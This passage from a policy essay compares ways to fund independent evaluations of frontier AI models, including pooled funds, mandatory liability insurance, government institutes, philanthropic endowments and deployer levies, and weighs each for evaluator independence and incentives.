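Competitors that pool money risk breaking antitrust law, because they might use the fund to exchange secrets or to agree to hold down evaluators' pay. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund, which the developers' industry body set up, also began under an outside manager.

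An independent fund manager would help keep developers' secrets from one another, but it would still buy evaluations for nearly every large developer and could push evaluators' fees down. A law that set each developer's contribution would reduce the legal risk further, because the companies would not have to agree on contributions themselves. It would also stop a developer from leaving the fund after a bad report.

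### The alternatives compared

Insurers, governments, donors and deployers could also pay for evaluations. Each arrangement would give a different party the power to choose an evaluator or stop paying it. A developer's free test would threaten some of these arrangements much more than others.

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who can cut the money? | Could a free in-house test replace it? |
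|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Lawmakers, or the public body that approves the budget | No, because developers owe the fee anyway |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund's manager | Each developer | Yes, if developers stop contributing and rely on their own tests |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, though the developer chooses the insurer | The insurer, or lawmakers if cover is compulsory | Partly, when the insurer has little to lose |
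| Government institute | The government | Lawmakers and ministers | Only if officials decide it is good enough |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Only if donors decide it is good enough |
| Deployers | Each deployer | Each deployer | Yes, especially for low-risk uses |

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks licensing the auditors that developers hire repeats the mistake made with credit ratings. He would instead require developers to carry insurance for harm they cause to others (*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, 2026). The insurer could employ evaluators or hire an independent firm. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so it wouldn't need to judge the models itself.

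An insurer can lose money by relying on a lenient evaluation. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an insured loss of $500 million. Ignoring the insurer's other costs, a fair annual premium would be $10 million. If the insurer believed a lenient evaluation that put the chance at 1%, it would charge $5 million and lose an average of $5 million a year. The insurer would therefore gain by paying up to $5 million for an accurate evaluation. An evaluator hired by the developer would earn the same fee whether or not the loss occurred.

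Insurers have supported testing before. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, and car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories themselves, but this may not show that hired testers can be trusted with AI. Weil argues that people who buy an appliance want serious tests because they are usually the ones it might injure. Buyers of an AI model may have less reason to want them, since the model may harm people who never bought it.

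An insurer could also solve part of the public-good problem. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects its neighbors too. No single owner gains enough to justify paying for all that protection, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered all 100 deployers in the earlier example would have reason to buy the $60,000 evaluation that none of them would buy alone, because the insurer would have to pay for the losses the evaluation could prevent.

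Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws on cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they failed to. One condition that matters is whether the company, without insurance, could cause more damage than it could pay for, which is plausible for a frontier developer.

### What insurers don't know

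The usual objection is that insurers have too little data on AI accidents to set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. Specialist policies typically cover no more than $25–50 million per customer, and OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds.

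Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers could base an AI developer's premium on its models' abilities, safety tests and uses, and charge more where the evidence was poor, so a developer that let evaluators see more would pay less.

Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. CSIS finds that it took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, customers fear that insurers will use internal information against them in disputes over claims. An insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing may also be sued, so it has a reason not to look. Compulsory insurance would create demand, but the law would also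 have to give insurers access and protect those that investigate.

Insurance also works badly for the worst disasters. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion and covers a developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year. It would have little reason to spend more than that on finding the danger.

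Weil accepts that insurance can't cover such risks. He suggests making insurers disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones, while the government watches for catastrophic risks. He also suggests charging every frontier developer a share of the cost if one of them causes a catastrophe, as American law does with nuclear reactor operators.

A similar proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) predicts that shared liability would make developers check one another's safety and perhaps set up a joint insurance company, as large American law firms have. Shared liability would give developers a much stronger reason to pay for good evaluations of their competitors. It would also bring back the antitrust problem, because developers would need to know a lot about one another's models. An independent insurance manager could receive that information without passing it on.

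CSIS raises a more political objection, that insurers would become unelected regulators. It replies that detailed laws are often out of date by the time they take effect. Lawmakers could also still decide which harms insurance must cover, leaving insurers to judge only how likely those harms are.

### Government institutes

A government institute has no customers to lose if a developer offers free tests. But a new government might cut its budget or tell it to study different risks. Government pay limits can also make it hard to compete with developers for staff.

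US policy priorities can change quickly. In March 2024, NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* recommended more federal support for independent auditing and enough government expertise to act as a backstop if auditors did poor work. Ten months later, President Trump rescinded the previous administration's main executive order on AI.

Charging developers fees could help protect a government testing agency from yearly budget disputes. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their medicines. The companies can't choose the reviewer, and the agency decides whether to approve the drug. An AI institute funded by similar fees would depend less on taxpayers, although lawmakers could still change its instructions.

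Weil objects that a government with enough expertise to supervise private evaluators closely would hardly need them. This objection is too strong if checking an evaluation takes fewer people than carrying one out. In Gujarat, engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings. A small institute could likewise check some private evaluations and reserve for itself the tests that need classified information.

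Public money doesn't guarantee evaluators access to models either. Anthropic, for example, decided to keep Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing. A public institute that can't require access needs the developer's permission, much as a nonprofit does.

### Donors

Philanthropic donors can pay for work that no customer wants, such as tests for a danger that has never caused a loss, and they don't need a law to act. But the field has so few large donors that losing one could hurt an evaluator as much as losing a developer's contract.

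Donors could reduce this dependence by giving an evaluator an endowment, which it would invest, spending only the returns. Meta's first payment to its Oversight Board provided roughly $22 million a year for six years. To spend that much each year at a 4% payout, an evaluator would need an endowment of about $540 million, about four times what Meta paid. But the money wouldn't run out after six years, and the donor couldn't later threaten to withhold it. The evaluator would have to invest outside the AI industry, or exposing a scandal could reduce its own income.

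An endowment makes an evaluator independent of its donors as well as of developers, so nobody could easily cut its funding if it became careless or kept testing for outdated risks. Donors could instead promise ten years of support with a review near the end. This would give the evaluator time to publish unpopular findings without funding it permanently.

### Deployers

Of these payers, deployers are the most easily drawn away from outside evaluators by a developer's free in-house test, because each can save money by accepting it. They could guard against this by paying into a common fund. If 1,000 deployers that each spent $1 million a year on AI models added 0.5% to their bills, they would raise $5 million. That would cover the $4 million in fixed costs of the hypothetical evaluator described earlier and leave enough for 50 tests at $20,000 each. A deployer that accepted the developer's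 test would then save nothing, because it would already have paid for the outside one.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how this could work for an AI tutor. A committee would choose an evaluator that knew about both AI and education, and the fund would pay for the test. The evaluator would give its findings to schools, parents, the developer and the company selling the tutor, in as much detail as each needed. Parents couldn't commission such a test themselves, and the company selling the tutor has a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

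Deployers would probably bear some of the cost of a levy even if developers paid it, because developers can raise their prices to recover it. Deployers might fairly object to paying to check risks that developers created. Kalkar and colleagues agree that developers should pay first, because they profit from the models and know the most about the dangers.
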